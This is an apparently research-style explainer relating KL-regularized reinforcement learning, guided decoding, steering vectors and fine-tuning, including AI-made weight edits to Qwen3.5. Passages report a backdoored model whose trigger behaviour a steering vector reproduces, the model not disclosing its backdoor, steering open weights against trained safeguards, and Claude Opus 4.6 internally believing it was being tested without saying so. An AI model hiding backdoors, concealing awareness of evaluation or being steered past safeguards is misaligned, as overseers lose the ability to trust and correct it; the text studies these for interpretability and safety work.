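When Ziegler and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on a reward, they subtracted a penalty for diverging from the original model. Let $p(x)$ be the original probability of a whole text $x$, and $r(x)$ its reward. Training of this kind looks for the distribution $q$ that maximizes

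$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Its inverse, $1/\beta$, replaces the $\beta$ that multiplied the reward in the formula for reward-guided decoding, so a small $\beta$ now means strong control. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect.

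With the penalty, the optimum is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, takes two steps. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the first expression below, and replacing $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ with $Z\,p^*(x)$ gives the second:

$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

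The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the whole text is a single word after "The service was", the reward is 1 for "great" and "fine" and 0 for the other two words, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimum gives the positive words 73% of the probability, the same as weighted decoding did with a bonus of 1. Its score $J$ is 0.62, which is an expected reward of 0.73 minus a divergence penalty of 0.11. The unchanged model scores 0.50. A model that produces only the two positive words scores 0.31, because its penalty of 0.69 outweighs the extra reward.

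### Reaching the same optimum without training

Guided decoding can sample from $p^*$ one token at a time if the guide knows the right value for every unfinished text:

$$V(x_{\le i}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r(x)/\beta} \,\big|\, x_{\le i}\big]$$

The average runs over all the ways in which the original model might complete the text. The program then draws each token from

$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \, e^{\left(V(x_{\le i}) - V(x_{<i})\right)/\beta}$$

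These probabilities sum to one, because averaging $e^{V/\beta}$ over the possible next tokens gives its value one token earlier. When we multiply them over a whole text, the intermediate values cancel, as the classifier's factors do under Bayes' rule. The product is $p(x)$ times the ratio of $e^{V/\beta}$ for the finished text to $e^{V/\beta}$ for the empty text. The value of a finished text is its reward, and for the empty text $e^{V/\beta}$ equals $Z$, so the product equals $p^*(x)$. Bayes' rule for guided decoding is the special case in which $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is $\log p(a \mid x)$.

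A model with an exact guide and a perfectly retrained model would therefore produce every text with the same probability, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning and decoding-time methods as two ways to approximate the same target distribution. Fine-tuning searches for the weights that bring the model's distribution closest to the target, while decoding-time methods such as rejection sampling, weighted decoding and PPLM try to sample from the target directly.

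Their account also distinguishes two kinds of failure. The reward may describe the wrong target, which harms retraining and guides equally, or the method may approximate the target badly. Retraining can fail in the second way because there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces $p^*$. Guides fail in this way because their values are estimates. If a value is wrong, the next-token weights no longer sum to one, the program has to rescale them, and the values of successive positions stop cancelling. A format mask in effect gives every permitted token the same value, so it distorts whole texts for the same reason.

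Many guides predict the average reward instead of the value in this formula. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* does this, which gives the best trade-off at each token but not over the whole text. Suppose opening A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while opening B leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, so such a guide scores them equally. With $\beta = 0.25$, however, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 7.4 for A and 27.8 for B. The target $p^*$ favours B almost four to one, because later guidance can still steer B towards the reward of 1.

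Real guides fall short by different amounts on different tasks. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, the best token-level guide nearly matched reinforcement learning on summaries, but on dialogue it did much worse than choosing the best of ten complete answers.

### A constant steering vector is a bias term

Steering has an even closer link to retraining. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and may add a fixed bias $b$. If the program adds a steering vector to the layer's output,

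$$(Wx + b) + \alpha s = Wx + (b + \alpha s)$$

the result is identical to that of an unsteered layer with the bias $b + \alpha s$. An engineer can thus run the original weights next to a program that adds the vector, or store the vector in the weights and delete the program. The edited Llama 2 that Li and colleagues released is of the second kind. The equivalence is exact only if the program adds the same vector at every position. Panickssery and colleagues left the prompt unsteered, whereas a stored bias would change how the model processes the prompt as well.

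Edits that depend on the activation can also be built into the weights, provided the dependence is linear. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ and the program changes $y$ to $y + Ay + c$, a layer with the matrix $(I + A)W$ and the bias $(I + A)b + c$ gives the same result. *WAQS* (2026) uses this fact to steer along the gradient of a probe's score. The gradient is constant for a linear probe but changes linearly with the activation for a quadratic one. Steering with a quadratic probe can therefore vary with the input and still be folded into the weights, so it adds no computation during generation.

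"The weights are unchanged" may therefore describe only where an engineer stores a change. Fine-tuning may change far more than a bias, so this doesn't mean that all retraining amounts to steering.

### Fine-tuning that acts like steering

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found cases in which it changes little more. They studied models that draw a general conclusion from narrow training data. For example, a model trained to choose the risky option in many invented situations, none of them labeled as risky, may afterward describe itself as risk-loving. In another task, the training data gave distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities, and the test asked which city "City 12345" was. A third task replaced a numerical function with a code name and showed only its inputs and outputs.

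The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on these tasks with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. Training the addition in only one layer often worked as well as training it in all layers, or better. They then recorded the vector that the addition contributed to the activations at each of 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the fine-tuning pushed the activations along a single line.

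The researchers extracted that direction and added it to the original model as an ordinary steering vector, which reproduced part of the effect, though less reliably than the LoRA did. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks. For the model trained to be safe, the tokens closest to the extracted vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". The researchers hypothesise that the base model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many tasks, so steering the model towards one of them changes its behaviour well beyond the training data.

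The most surprising case was a backdoor, where the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding the same vector at the last position of every prompt, with or without the trigger, gave almost perfect results on new examples of the same kind, even though the task would seem to require a condition. The vector may make the last token's attention query match the trigger's key, so that it has an effect only when the trigger is present. Restoring the original queries made the trigger ineffective, which supports this explanation.

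The finding is limited in scope. Neither LoRA nor steering got the backdoored model to report that it had a backdoor. For cities and functions, the program added the trained vectors only at the code names, so the choice of where to steer came from outside the vectors. A cosine of −1 also means LoRA sometimes pushed the opposite way along the line, which a constant vector can't do. The researchers also chose tasks that depend on one general concept, where a single direction is most likely to be enough.

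### Where steering and fine-tuning differ

Adila and Cooper (2025), in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, worked out which weight changes steering can match in general. In most current models the feed-forward block is a gated unit, which computes

$$m(h) = \sigma(W_g h) \odot W_u h, \qquad y = W_d\, m(h)$$

where $h$ is the input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. If fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

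$$\Delta y \approx (\delta W_d)\, m + W_d\, \delta m$$

The second term comes from the changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$. Steering the block's input also changes $m$, so it may be able to reproduce this term. It can't in general reproduce the first term, because its effect on the block's output still passes through the old $W_d$. If fine-tuning makes the block write in a new direction, no change to the input will produce that direction.

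Steering the block's output avoids the problem, but a fixed vector still isn't enough. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to the weight through which one neuron writes to the stream. If the neuron's value is 2 in one text and 0 in another, the change adds 2 in the first and nothing in the second, while a constant vector must add the same amount in both. A linear edit such as LoReFT can match this variation if the change in $W_d$ is simple enough to fit into the edit's few directions.

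Even a perfect imitation of the fine-tuned feed-forward block would miss what fine-tuning changes in the attention block, which reaches the residual stream by another route. The feed-forward output makes up only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's total output. Adila and Cooper therefore recommend steering the stream after both blocks have added to it. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at that point would reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly. This "oracle" is useless in practice because it requires the fine-tuned model, but it shows what a steering method has to learn. The oracle vectors lay close to a small number of directions, yet the best linear formula for predicting them from the activations did no better than LoReFT.

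Adila, Cooper and colleagues later trained small edits at that point in every layer (*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, 2026). Training only 0.04% as many parameters as the model has, they came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's average accuracy. Two models with the same accuracy can still behave differently elsewhere. These edits also depend on the input, so the result doesn't extend to a single constant vector.

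Steering and fine-tuning still differ in principle. Steering after the layer receives only the sum of the layer's input and the block's contribution. An input of 2 and a contribution of 1 along some direction give the same sum as an input of 1 and a contribution of 2, so steering can't treat the two cases differently. Fine-tuning the block can change its contribution but not the input. Training both together, with a constraint to keep them from learning the same thing, beat the better of the two by up to 3.8%.

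The conversion also works in the other direction, from a weight update to a steering vector. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) multiply a LoRA update by a strength $s$ and measure how fast each activation changes as $s$ rises from zero. They average this rate over many prompts to get a constant steering vector. Treating the change as linear introduces an error, and their bound on it grows with $s^2$. Using the average introduces a second error, because the rate differs between prompts. They report that these vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than earlier steering methods.

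Behaviour changes made through the weights may still carry over better to new situations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, subtracts the second copy's weight changes from the first's, and adds the difference to the original model. In the paper's tests, this method often controlled the behaviour further from the training data than activation steering did, before general ability declined.

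### The Astra edit

A public dispute about the relation between weights and steering began in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics without gradients or a training loop. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper presents this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks.

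The small model's main problem was that it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Before the edit, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and afterward 33% did. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the procedure from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair reasoning productively and the other going round in circles.
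2. It computed an ordinary difference-of-means vector from their activations, scaled it to length 1 and used it as a "loop direction" $u$.
3. In layers 15 and 19, it chose the 64 feed-forward neurons that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text.
4. It changed each of those neurons' output vectors $w_j$ to $w_j - 6\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$.

The last step reverses and enlarges a neuron's contribution along $u$, turning an amount $a$ into $-5a$. If $v$ collects the changes for all the neurons, the edited layer adds

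$$(v \cdot h_t)\, u$$

to the residual stream at token $t$, where $h_t$ holds the neurons' current values. The direction is fixed and the strength depends linearly on the activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, conclude that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering and that Astra acted as a clever researcher using known techniques. They also found that training the part that sets the strength, while keeping the same $u$, could improve the result.

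Their reading is right about the mechanism. The edit is stronger when the model is looping. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that the chosen neurons write 40% to 56% more along $u$ in looping text than in answers that finish. Barry also supports this reading, using a standard optimization method to choose the neurons and strengths. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights instead of about 130,000. With Astra's direction, it scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for the original edit in the same test. With a direction computed from the model's own loops, it scored 47.8%.

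In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects to the word "natively" because Astra used Python and could run the model on up to 50 batches of texts. Astra worked from the raw numbers alone only in experiments on far smaller networks. In a later replication, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude found the same fix in different weights.

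Syed also trained a simpler weight edit that had almost the same effect as adding a constant vector. Qwen3.5 has no bias terms, so training instead changed the output weights of a few channels in the first three layers whose values hardly vary from token to token (one averaged 2.24, with a standard deviation of 0.18). Changing those weights adds nearly the same vector at every token. When Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead, its average KL divergence from the edited model was 0.010 per token, compared with 0.108 without them. On 96 problems, the unedited model with the vectors scored 45.8% and the edited model scored 42.7%, although the edited model finished more of its answers.

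### Persona vectors at inference and during training

Retraining and steering can also work together. Lambert describes persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Their method takes a plain-language description of a character trait, automatically obtains responses with and without the trait, and computes a difference-of-means vector from them. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, which is useful because fine-tuning for one purpose can change a model's character in unintended ways. A developer can also monitor the trait by tracking how far the activations lie along the vector.

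Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias, so it matters whether the developer adds it during training or at inference. For example, a new training set might shift the activations by 3 along the direction for sycophancy. If the developer steers only at inference, training writes this shift into the weights, and the vector subtracts 3 whenever the model runs. The sycophancy returns if someone leaves out the vector. The developer can instead add 3 along the same direction during training. The vector then already supplies the shift, so the weights need to change less to produce it. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the model runs without any intervention.

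In a linear model with a single bias, the two approaches would give the same output. A real network can fit the training data in many ways, so some of the unwanted trait may still get into the weights, and subtracting a vector from a model that never depended on it can disturb other behaviour.

### What remains in the model

Inference-time control lasts only while the intervention is applied, so anyone who copies the weights without the guide or the vector has the original model. Storing the vector as a bias prevents accidental loss, but someone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and undo the change. This matters mainly for models with published weights. As the blogger Goedecke points out, people who use a model through a company's interface can't access the activations, and the company can simply train the model to behave as it wants. Anyone who runs the weights can also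 steer the model against its trained safeguards.

The model's knowledge and abilities also remain. When a guide is used to detoxify GPT-2, GPT-2 still assigns the same probabilities to insults, and the guide then lowers them. Steering changes computation inside the network, but only from the layer where the program adds the vector. Given the same text, the earlier layers compute the same results as before.

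A word filter doesn't act on this computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the activations indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it never mentioned this in its answer. A word filter would have had nothing to remove, and any influence the belief had on the answer would have remained.

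Suppressing a word can also fail simply because its probability moves to another unwanted word. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also accepts images, for six tasks such as transcribing documents. On whole pages, Qwen usually began its answer with web-page code or a code block, and this first token determined the format of everything after it. When Claude suppressed one wrong opening, the probability moved to the next wrong one. The edits that worked on English pages adjusted the first token more carefully and cut the rate of wrong characters by up to 46%.

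The same experiment shows that such edits do little for a skill the model lacks. The small model reads Arabic handwriting poorly, and the agent calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's first choice would raise the probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. One edit lowered the error rate by 20% by making the model more consistent in writing what it had partly recognized, but no edit corrected the misreading itself. On English handwriting, the rate of wrong words fell by 40%, mostly because the edit made the model put a space before punctuation marks, as the reference texts do. Takehi and colleagues had earlier found the same limit with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops and whose mathematics Astra could hardly improve.

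The formula for the optimum gives one reason. If $p(x)$ is zero, $p^*(x)$ is zero for any reward, and a very small probability is almost as hard to overcome. If one text has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, raising that text's probability from one in a billion to one half requires $1/\beta$ to be about 21. At that strength, an error of 0.1 in the guide's score changes the odds by a factor of about eight. The guide will probably make such errors, because the model's own writing contains almost no examples of the text the guide should favour.

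Inference-time control can still produce texts that a model would rarely write on its own, as long as the model finds each successive word reasonably likely. FUDGE could write couplets that GPT-2 alone never managed, because GPT-2's candidates often included a word that fitted the metre or rhyme, and the classifiers could recognize it. A guiding model can also contribute knowledge of its own, as the small tuned model does in proxy tuning. The combined system is then more capable than the large model alone, but the large model's weights stay the same.

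### Fine-tuning can be shallow too

The limit on rare texts also applies to ideal reinforcement learning, since its optimum is the same reweighted distribution. Several results suggest that real training often does little more than this reweighting. Syed's edits raised the model's MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% with 4,096 tokens per answer. But the unedited model scored 41.0% with its reasoning mode switched off, and the edits made no difference in that mode. A LoRA that changed 409 million weights also reached 41.0%, no better than an edit of 1,398 weights, and the LoRA and the edits all mainly taught the model to stop.

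Syed also cites an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the 21.4-point gain must have come from abilities the model already had. Proxy tuning's largely stylistic effect supports the same conclusion, as does the fact that vectors from a base model can steer its chat version.

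A permanent change to the weights can therefore be as superficial as a steering vector, and the old behaviour may be just as easy to recover. But training can also make deeper changes. Hennara and colleagues note that gradient training on the same kind of data teaches small models to read Arabic, which none of the agent's edits achieved.
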